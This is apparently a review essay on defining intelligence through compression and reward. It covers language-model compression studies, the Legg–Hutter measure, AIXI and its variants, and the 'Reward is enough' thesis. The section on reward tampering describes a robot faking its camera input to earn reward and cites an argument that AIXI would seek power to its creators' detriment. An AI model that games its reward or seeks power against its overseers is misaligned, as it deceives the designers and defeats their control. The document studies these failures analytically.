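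Delétang and colleagues tested whether models trained mainly on text could compress other kinds of data. They took 1 GB each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and cut them into 2,048-byte pieces for the language models. They compared the largest model, Chinchilla 70B (70 billion weights), with gzip, a general-purpose compressor, and with PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and audio. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The figures for gzip, PNG and FLAC are for uncut data.

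| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

The paper's abstract reports lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, Chinchilla, a model trained on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC.

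Chinchilla had probably seen few if any images or recordings in this form. It picked up regularities from the earlier part of each piece and used them to predict the rest, which is called in-context learning. The small Transformer could not do this, and its codes for images and speech were more than twice as long as the originals. Chinchilla's results on images and speech are better evidence for the compression proposal than its result on Wikipedia, because they show a system finding patterns in unfamiliar data.

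Counting the model's weights as part of the compressed output reverses the result. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, compared with 1 GB of data to compress. On text, Chinchilla saves 24 percentage points more than gzip, so it would need to compress about 580 GB to make up for the size of its weights. Delétang and colleagues found that each dataset size has an optimal model size, beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save. Using existing language models, Tsai (2026) reduced the total for enwik9, including the model, to around 18% of the original size, compared with 11% for fx2-cmix.

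Someone who defines intelligence as finding short programs cannot simply ignore the 140 GB of weights. One argument for leaving them out is that people use a language model on far more than 1 GB of text, so its size becomes negligible when spread over everything it predicts. Another approach is to count the short training program instead of the weights, as nncp does. The compressed size then also includes the extra bits needed to encode text early in training, when the model predicts poorly. This approach is closer to the original theory, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model because the receiver has to repeat the whole training run.

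### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether better compressors also do better on tasks in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each field, they collected recent text that the models were unlikely to have been trained on: web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers. They measured compression in bits per character because different models divide text into tokens of different lengths.

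Models that used fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. The correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95 in each field and −0.93 overall, where −1 would be a perfect line. Overall scores typically differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points, which Huang and colleagues consider small because changing the wording of a prompt can shift a score by several points.

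The relationship between compression and task scores was significantly weaker when the text did not match the task, for example when mathematics scores were compared with compression of general web pages. Researchers therefore have to choose suitable text for each field, because the result does not identify one general compression ability that predicts scores in all of them.

Alibaba's three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics correlation because a separate check suggested that the models had seen benchmark questions during training. The Deepseek-coder models consistently scored higher in coding than predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected that training on similar tasks was responsible, but had no reliable way to check. Excluding contaminated scores is reasonable, but it makes the correlation depend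 partly on judgements about which scores to trust.

The relationship between compression and ability may not be linear either. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo et al., 2025) reports a logarithmic relationship between coding ability and bits per character, measured after a light round of extra training to make the comparison between models fairer. A short stretch of a logarithmic curve looks almost straight, so this result and the earlier linear one could both be right over different ranges. If the relationship is logarithmic, better compressors would still rank higher, but the improvement from saving a tenth of a bit would depend on how well the model already compresses.

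A correlation of this strength is good evidence that compression is a useful scale for comparing similar language models. Compression is also easy to measure, since it requires fresh text but no questions or marking. But the correlation does not show that intelligence consists of compression. Benchmark scores are only a proxy for intelligence, and a model's size and training data may improve both its compression and its scores. Similarly, primary school children with larger feet tend to read better because older children have both larger feet and more schooling.

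All 31 systems that Huang and colleagues tested were language models, but a definition of intelligence has to cover other kinds of system too. The one-billion-weight version of Chinchilla compressed enwik9 to 11.3% of its original size, not counting the model's weights. This is almost the same as fx2-cmix achieved, although Chinchilla saw only 2,048 bytes at a time and fx2-cmix could learn from the whole file. Yet nobody would expect fx2-cmix to answer history questions or write software just because it compresses Wikipedia well. Huang and colleagues also restricted their study to base models, which have had only pretraining, because models trained further to answer users are no longer general-purpose compressors. Their result therefore does not directly cover the chatbots that most people use.

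Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, use compression to measure a model's efficiency. They take the number of bits the model saves per token, subtract a fixed offset, and divide by the base-2 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations per token. For example, if the average token takes 36 bits uncompressed and 3 bits with the model, the model saves 33 bits. Subtracting 24, the offset for their mixed text, leaves 9. If the model uses 2³³ operations per token, its information capacity is 9/33, or about 0.27. A model that used twice as many operations would have to save about 0.27 more bits per token to get the same score.

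Yuan and colleagues tested 56 open models on five datasets and found that models of different sizes in the same series had nearly the same information capacity. Because they chose the offset to produce this consistency, the finding is that a single offset for each dataset works across many series. Unlike the Hutter Prize, which penalises program length and limits running time, information capacity penalises computation and ignores length.

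### When a good compressor is a poor predictor

Delétang and colleagues also did the reverse, turning the compressor gzip into a predictor. They measured how much longer gzip's output became with each possible next byte, and gave higher probabilities to bytes that lengthened it less. When they used these probabilities to complete half-finished images, the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's.

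*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) explains why turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. A code gives a probability to each complete message, but a predictor needs the probability of the next token, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the messages that could follow. There may be too many of these to add up. The calculation becomes feasible if the compressor is monotone, meaning that its codewords are in the same alphabetical order as the messages. Messages with the same beginning then have codewords in one unbroken range, and the predictor can find the two ends of that range by binary search.

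Mazor and colleagues prove that efficient next-token predictors and efficient monotone compressors are equivalent to within two bits per message. Arithmetic coding is monotone, so it turns a good predictor into a good compressor. A good compressor that is not monotone may be useless for prediction if, as most cryptographers believe, there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

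Prediction and compression are equivalent given unlimited computation, but for real machines the equivalence depends on the type of compressor. Suppose that every document starts with 1,000 bits generated from a random 100-bit key and ends with the key itself. A compressor that reads the whole document first can store only the key, which takes 100 bits, and regenerate the rest. A predictor has to work from left to right. If the generator is secure, the predictor cannot tell the first 1,000 bits from coin flips, so it uses about 1,000 bits to encode them before it reaches the key.

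Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that accounts for these limits. They start with MDL's two-part description, a hypothesis plus the data encoded using it, and require the hypothesis to run within a time limit. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the hypothesis in the shortest such description. It measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract. The remaining bits measure how much of the data looks random to that learner.

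The 1,000 generated bits have low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the key are short. They also have almost no epiplexity, because a learner that cannot break the generator has nothing to extract. Real coin flips have almost no epiplexity either. A large collection of software or prose has much more, because a learner can find and reuse many patterns in it. Pretraining loss measures only the bits left over after learning, so two datasets can give the same loss even if one contains far more to learn. On this view, a compression account of intelligence should include how much structure a system has extracted as well as the final length of its code.

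A predictor can also miss a short program that it has the time to run. A language model that has not memorised the digits of π has to treat each one as a guess among ten, which takes about 3.3 bits per digit to encode, while a short program can generate any number of them. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by giving a model a sequence and asking it to write the shortest program that produces it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, leading models when the researchers designed the test, did poorly on both real and artificial sequences. Models trained on artificial sequences did better on those, but the gains carried over poorly to real data. The test is closer to the original definition than pretraining loss is, because the model has to produce an explicit program. It also measures coding skill, so a low score may mean that the model found a pattern but could not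 write compact code for it.

### Scoring a whole agent in bits

AI agents can look things up, run programs and check their own work, but the loss of the underlying model does not measure these abilities. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) therefore measures how many bits a complete system needs to reconstruct a target, and treats the reduction in bits from adding a component as that component's value.

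| Task | Added component | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Wikipedia text | A tool that reverses each line | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| Chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
| Answering questions | Relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |
| Designing proteins | Feedback from a checker | 402.99 per protein | 27.58 per protein |

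In the chess test, the language model first treats 100 games as ordinary text. A program then lists the legal moves in each position, and the system divides all the probability among them, so impossible moves no longer receive any. In the question test, irrelevant documents saved only about 3 bits on average and made the answer harder to predict for 24 of the 100 questions.

In the protein task, the system may produce any protein that passes certain tests for membership of the right family, rather than an exact copy, and the code only needs to identify a successful attempt. With feedback, the success rate rose from 68% to 98%. Under Qin and Zhang's coding rules, identifying a success among 32 attempts takes about six bits, so each failure must have required over 1,000 bits on average. Nearly all of the 375-bit saving therefore comes from the 30 extra successes out of 100, and the bit score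 here adds little information beyond the success rate. The bit score is more informative when success is very rare. A component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ saves 90 bits, although an ordinary test would record a failure either way.

Unlike the Hutter Prize, Qin and Zhang do not count the size of the model, the tools or the documents, because they assume that the sender and the receiver both have them. A system with all the answers in its database would therefore need almost no bits, even if it could work out very little for itself. The score is useful for identifying which parts of an agent help with a given task, but as a definition of intelligence it would need some rule about what the system may start with. Qin and Zhang describe their five small experiments as exploratory and warn against extending the numbers to deployed systems.

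### Concepts and causes

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared the way language models group words with the categories people used in classic psychology experiments. The models' broad categories were similar to people's, but they captured finer distinctions less well, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the researchers' measure, the models compressed concepts more aggressively than people, who kept more detail. People may need that detail for purposes the measure leaves out, such as deciding what to do with a particular bird, although anyone who equates intelligence with compression would have to count the models' greater compression as an advantage.

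Two models can compress data equally well even if only one of them has the causes right. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the pavement is wet on three-quarters of rainy days and a quarter of dry ones. One model first predicts rain, then predicts the pavement from the rain. Another first predicts whether the pavement is wet, with a probability of one half, then predicts rain with a probability of three-quarters if the pavement is wet and a quarter if it is dry. Both give a rainy day with a wet pavement a probability of 3/8, which takes about 1.4 bits to encode. Their probabilities match for every other combination too, so their code lengths are identical on any record of the weather. But if each model's order is taken as the order of cause and effect, the second wrongly predicts that hosing down the pavement would make rain more likely.

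The opposing argument is that real data come from many different situations. If 100 towns have different amounts of rain but the same kind of pavement, a causal model, which predicts the state of the pavement from rain, needs one number per town for the frequency of rain and two shared numbers for how pavements respond, or 102 in all. A model that predicts rain from the pavement needs three numbers per town, or 300 in all, because the chance that a wet pavement means rain depends on how often it rains there. The causal model is therefore shorter. Text also contains many descriptions of people intervening in the world, including reports of experiments, and a model that has causes backwards will predict those badly.

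Causal knowledge is therefore useful for compression, but not always necessary. The advantage disappears if all the data come from one town. Pretraining loss also doesn't count the size of the network, so a large one could store all 300 numbers without penalty. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them will keep doing so as long as its photographs come from fields. How much a language model learns about causes therefore depends on whether its training text includes enough varied conditions and interventions for a wrong causal model to compress it worse than the right one. An agent that can act does not have to rely on such text, because it can intervene itself, for example by hosing down the pavement and checking whether it rains.

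## AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Most of the definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected mention success at a goal, which a compressor does not need. Their own measure, universal intelligence, therefore scores agents by the reward they obtain. The measure grew out of AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter described in 2000 and that achieves the highest possible score on it.

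### From an informal definition to a formula

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) started from six expert definitions of intelligence, such as W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience". An agent that already knew everything about its environment would not need to learn, so they concluded that intelligence concerns a range of possible environments. A machine built for one environment may do better there than a more intelligent agent that has to learn.

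To define "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" mathematically, Legg and Hutter first needed a way to give the agent a goal. They chose a reward signal, because a built-in goal would limit each agent to one purpose and verbal instructions would exclude even dogs and cats. The signal works like an animal trainer's treats. The agent's goal is always to get more reward, but the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

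They also had to decide how to compare early and late rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent looks only about 20 steps ahead, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore dropped the discount factor and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, for example by giving a reward of 1/2 for the first correct answer, 1/4 for the second and so on.

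The measure covers every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. This includes random environments, since a program can calculate the probabilities of a coin toss without predicting the result. Critics object that the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, and that even if such a law were found, a computable approximation would still be extremely accurate.

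There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and argue that IQ tests already do something similar. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58, but test-setters mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

The complete definition is

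Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the universal intelligence of agent π. Σ means "add up over all the environments", μ is one environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected return there, a number between 0 and 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. An elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Averaging over many environments also reduces the effect of luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after each yes and keeping it after each no. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will say yes, but the stranger shoots anyone who says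 yes to that note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. That player does better in this world, but worse in the simpler and more heavily weighted world where the stranger never shoots.

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and so does one that also remembers the step before. Looking ahead also raises the score. In a playground environment, resting at the bottom of a slide gives 1/16 of the reward that sliding down at the same step would, and climbing gives none. An agent that considers only the next reward rests, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs and then slides, and receives about five times as much reward over the two steps.

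The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a tiny weight. A giant lookup table like Blockhead would score highly if its answers worked in enough environments, and Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about performance. They also reject proposals to include efficiency in the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

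Another objection comes from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats any other on average if all problems are equally likely. The theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because the measure weights problems unequally, but the ranking of agents then depends on the choice of weights.

### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of 5, 8 and 12 bits. A specialist gets the maximum return in the simplest one and nothing in the others. A generalist gets 0.8 in the simplest and the maximum in the other two.

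| Environment | Weight | Specialist's return | Adds to score | Generalist's return | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.03125 | 0.8 | 0.02500 |
| 8 bits | 0.00391 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00391 |
| 12 bits | 0.00024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00024 |
| Total | | | 0.0313 | | 0.0292 |

The specialist wins, which seems to contradict the idea that intelligence is general.

This is mostly an artefact of using only three environments. The 5-bit environment has 88% of the weight in the example, but in the full sum its weight would be 1/32, out of a total that can be as high as 1. The specialist leads by only 0.0021. If the remaining environments had a combined weight of 0.5, the generalist would overtake the specialist by scoring just over 0.004 more on average in those environments.

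Part of the problem remains in the full sum. A single environment with a 1,000-bit description has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so skill in that environment alone makes almost no difference to the score, however useful it may be to people. A modest improvement in one very simple game can count for more. Complex environments matter to the score only when an agent can learn to do well in a large number of them.

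The result also depends on the choice of universal computer. If the second environment took 5 bits to describe on another computer and the first took 8, the generalist would score higher, 0.0346 to 0.0039.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI combines a version of Solomonoff's predictor with planning. Each program is now a candidate environment, which takes actions as input and produces observations and rewards. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the rule for choosing an action, which in simplified notation is

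arg max Σ … max Σ [total reward] × Σ 2⁻ᴸ.

The last sum covers the programs that fit both the history so far and one possible future, and L is a program's length. The other sums cover what the environment might do at each step, and each "max" selects the agent's best response. "Arg max" gives the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, receives an observation and a reward, drops the programs that predicted something else, and plans again.

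Suppose two programs fit the history of a machine with two levers. In both, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever never gives a reward in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and always gives a reward of 1 in the second, which is 12 bits long. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so the right lever has a 0.2 probability of giving a reward. If AIXI has one pull remaining, it chooses the left lever, because 0.5 is more than the right lever's expected reward of 0.2.

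If AIXI has ten pulls, staying with the left lever earns 5. Trying the right lever first earns 10 if it pays and 4.5 if it doesn't, since AIXI can go back to the left for the other nine pulls. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries the right lever, as it would with any number of pulls above four. AIXI therefore explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward, without needing a separate motive for curiosity.

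AIXI gets the highest possible universal intelligence score if its predictions weight environments the same way the measure does. But it is uncomputable because it relies on Solomonoff's predictor. Even with a computable predictor, planning would be impractical because there are too many possible sequences to consider. For example, with two actions and four possible observation–reward pairs, there are eight possibilities per step and more than a billion sequences for ten steps.

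### Monte Carlo AIXI and the AIQ test

Veness and colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI, usually called MC-AIXI. It predicts each new bit from the most recent ones using context tree weighting, which mixes many models that look back by different amounts and gives more weight to simpler ones. It plans by sampling possible futures and concentrating on the actions that look most promising, instead of checking every sequence.

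Veness and colleagues report encouraging results on problems with chance and hidden information. They also prove that this kind of agent predicts well if its set of models contains a good model of the environment. This guarantee is much weaker than one covering every computable environment, because MC-AIXI considers far fewer models than AIXI.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs in BF, an eight-instruction language to which they added an instruction for random numbers. Each program served as an environment, reading the agent's actions and returning rewards between −100 and 100. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled environments. Long programs are less likely to be generated, so the test does not need to calculate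 K or apply weights.

Some programs never stop, so Legg and Veness discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 steps between actions. Each program's random first bit determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. Legg and Veness ran each program both ways to make their estimates more precise.

They tested six agents. In runs of 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI scored highest, followed by three versions of Q-learning, then an agent that tracked only the average reward for each action, and finally the random agent. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the other agents stayed in the same order. More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Having it use more of its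 history stopped helping at a depth of about eight, although the margin of error was too large to be sure.

The sampled programs are also relevant to the three-environment example because very short programs did not decide the whole score. Nearly 40% of the sample had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had more than twenty. By thirty symbols, the researchers found many environments incomprehensible.

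The ranking matched what Legg and Veness expected and survived small changes to the test, such as different numbers of symbols. This is encouraging, but they used only one simple computer, and they describe the result as a single data point on whether such computers give sensible rankings. All the agents were also reinforcement learners. In a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the test's random patterns suited algorithms better than people. When a test gives people and a simple algorithm similar scores, it seems more likely that its environments leave out much of what people mean by intelligence than that people are less intelligent than they think.

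### When a bad universal computer makes AIXI stupid

Solomonoff's predictor eventually recovers from a poor choice of universal computer, because every new symbol tests all its hypotheses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI may never recover, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and imagine a world that behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose a universal computer on which this world has a short program and therefore a high probability. Following the policy cannot provide evidence against this world, which looks the same as the ordinary ones until the agent deviates. They call the resulting prior the dogmatic prior.

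For example, they can give the threatening world a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. AIXI's expected return from disobeying is then at most about 9% of the maximum. If the policy's expected return is more than 10% of the maximum, AIXI will follow it, however much better the alternatives really are.

The new computer needs only about four extra bits to run programs written for the old one. Those four bits raise the limit on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor by about 1.4, but they can determine everything AIXI ever does. If the new computer makes AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

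Universal intelligence scores also depend on the choice of computer. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a scale that uses a different computer, and any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some computer. Another bad prior, the "indifference prior", makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

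Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the property gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that does nothing. For any two policies that behave differently, there is a computable environment that, from the point where their actions first differ, gives the first policy the maximum reward forever and the second none. The second therefore cannot do at least as well as the first in every environment.

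Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal computer, so it is hard to dismiss Leike and Hutter's examples on the grounds that nobody would choose such computers. Leike and Hutter agree that the examples are unnatural. Markus Müller tried to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring short translations to and from an ordinary computer does not help much, because "ordinary" still has to be defined and a simple dogma such as "do nothing" takes few bits to build in.

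Legg and Veness expect powerful agents such as AIXI to score well whichever reference computer the measure uses, if they can train on sample environments before the test. But training cannot correct a dogmatic agent that never departs from its initial policy.

Forcing the agent to explore is a more promising remedy. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this and, averaged over time, eventually acts optimally from whatever situation it has reached, regardless of the choice of computer. An agent can meet this standard even after falling into a trap with very low rewards, as long as it does the best it can there. BayesExp must also sometimes take actions that it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous. In environments where every mistake is reversible, an agent like AIXI can learn to act optimally if it looks far enough ahead. But some mistakes in real environments are irreversible, so an agent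 needs reasonable beliefs about danger before it starts.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard once someone has chosen a reference computer. This mainly weakens the case for universal intelligence as an objective scale. An engineer who wants an agent for a known range of tasks can choose weights that suit those tasks, but the score then measures performance on that range.

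### Agents that are part of their own world

AIXI's hypotheses describe everything except AIXI itself. AIXI sends actions into the world and receives observations from it, but its computation takes place outside that world. A real agent, however, runs on a computer that is part of the world, and other agents may be trying to predict it.

A world containing a second AIXI is also missing from AIXI's hypotheses, because they include only worlds that a program can at least approximate, and AIXI is too hard to compute. Two AIXIs are therefore not guaranteed to learn to predict each other. Adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses does not solve this. The first agent may change its policy in response, so the second needs a new hypothesis too, and so on without end.

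One solution uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably output, even if that program consults the same device. With such an oracle, the agents' hypotheses can include worlds containing other agents of the same kind.

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different change in 2023. Their Self-AIXI learns to predict its own behaviour as well as the environment. For each possible next action, it estimates the return if it takes that action and then behaves as it expects itself to, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. It no longer has to search every sequence of future actions. (*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) relates Self-AIXI to empowerment.)

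The original proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was among the policies it considered, without showing how to construct such a set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs one using reflective oracles. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead makes Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action, and proves without the unjustified assumptions that it then becomes nearly optimal.

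Self-AIXI still models itself separately from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two models with a single set of hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent can then treat its own choices as evidence about other agents.

This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. But an agent facing an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, and 3 points are better than 1. If an agent thinks the other player will match its choice with probability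 p, it expects 3p points from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting. Cooperation is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always leads an agent to expect some similarity between itself and its environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the program that describes it can reuse most of one agent's code for the other. Compression therefore affects which agents cooperate, because it affects how similar they expect others to be.

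Decision theorists disagree about whether cooperating with a copy is rational. Causal decision theorists recommend defecting, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would most want to learn it had taken. Their theory therefore changes the standard of rational action as well as the agent's model of the world.

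A single model of actions and observations is not enough. Joint AIXI, which Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter described in 2025, uses Solomonoff's predictor to predict both, but its own behaviour is too hard to compute to be among its hypotheses, and it fails to learn from some sequences. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with hypotheses that can refer to the predictor itself, and prove that such a predictor exists. No computer can run it, however, so the theory does not explain how an agent with limited computing power should reason about itself.

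### Death or ignorance

Some of AIXI's candidate programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1, say 0.9. Researchers usually interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose that it may instead represent complete ignorance about what comes next.

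They consider an environment in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth only 2/3 if the end of the interaction means death, with no further reward.

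Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent does not know what happens after the program stops predicting. Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible rewards. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same value.

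Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The death interpretation also has the odd consequence that an agent whose rewards are all negative would prefer to die. Adding the same amount to every reward could therefore change whether it prefers to survive.

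### Agents that tamper with their reward

Universal intelligence counts reward regardless of how the agent obtains it. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows a clean room, and actually cleaning earns an average of 0.7. If it covers the lens with a photograph of a clean room, it will receive 1 every time. AIXI would do this once it had learned that the trick worked and had no downside, and doing so would raise its universal intelligence score.

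Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem in 2011 by imagining a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that an ideal reward-seeking agent would use the box, while an agent that sought knowledge would not.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that if the agent had complete control over rewards, it could constantly give itself the maximum, and their framework would become meaningless. They compare this to people taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues rewards.

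In a simulated test such as AIQ, the environment's program calculates the reward, so any trick that earns reward is within the rules. A physical agent's reward passes through sensors and wires that the agent may be able to tamper with. One of Wyeth and Hutter's reasons for extending AIXI to other goals is a 2022 argument by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne that AIXI would arguably seek power to its creators' detriment, whatever rewards they chose.

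In their version, the designer assigns a value to each complete history of actions and observations, and the agent need not receive a reward signal. Not every assignment of values works mathematically. For example, if an agent can collect a prize only once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t at step t, the agent always does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is best.

This would let a designer penalise the robot for covering its lens. But the photograph produces the same observations as a clean room, so the designer has to anticipate each such trick and penalise the actions involved. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have less reason to deceive themselves, because they soon learn all they can from an unchanging photograph, but they also have no particular reason to clean the room.

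## The claim that reward is enough

Universal intelligence scores an agent by the reward it collects, but does not explain how the agent acquires the abilities that earn reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the pursuit of reward produces these abilities. The four researchers all worked at the AI company DeepMind and include David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning.

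The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To avoid going hungry, it has to recognise good nuts, choose hiding places, remember them, and bluff other animals that might steal its store. It isn't directly rewarded for remembering or bluffing. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would benefit from understanding conversation, which helps it predict the next mess, and from enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

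The argument has five steps:

1. A single number that measures progress, the reward, can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. In a rich environment, collecting a lot of reward requires many different abilities.
3. An agent that collects a lot of reward there must therefore have those abilities, even if nobody trained them separately.
4. A sufficiently powerful agent can learn to collect a lot of reward by trial and error.
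5. Such an agent, in a rich enough environment, will therefore become generally intelligent.

Most of the doubt is about whether rich environments require every ability and whether an agent can learn them all by trial and error. Silver and colleagues call the second claim a conjecture. They make no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

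"Reward is enough" also argues that reward explains abilities better than a separate objective for each one. An objective for perception might count how often an animal mistakes a crocodile for a log, but how much that mistake matters depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming. Game theorists often describe social intelligence as playing an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. In rock–paper–scissors, that means choosing each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anyone. But against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, an agent that maximises reward would learn to always play paper, which wins an average of a quarter of a point per round.

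The argument explains how intelligence could arise but does not define it. For a definition, Silver and colleagues quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Someone could accept this definition and still doubt that trial and error will ever produce much intelligence. The claim about reward is also compatible with defining intelligence as compression, if agents learn to compress because it helps them earn more reward.

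### What AlphaZero shows

The best evidence in the paper is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. DeepMind gave it the rules, a procedure for searching through possible moves, and a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every earlier step.

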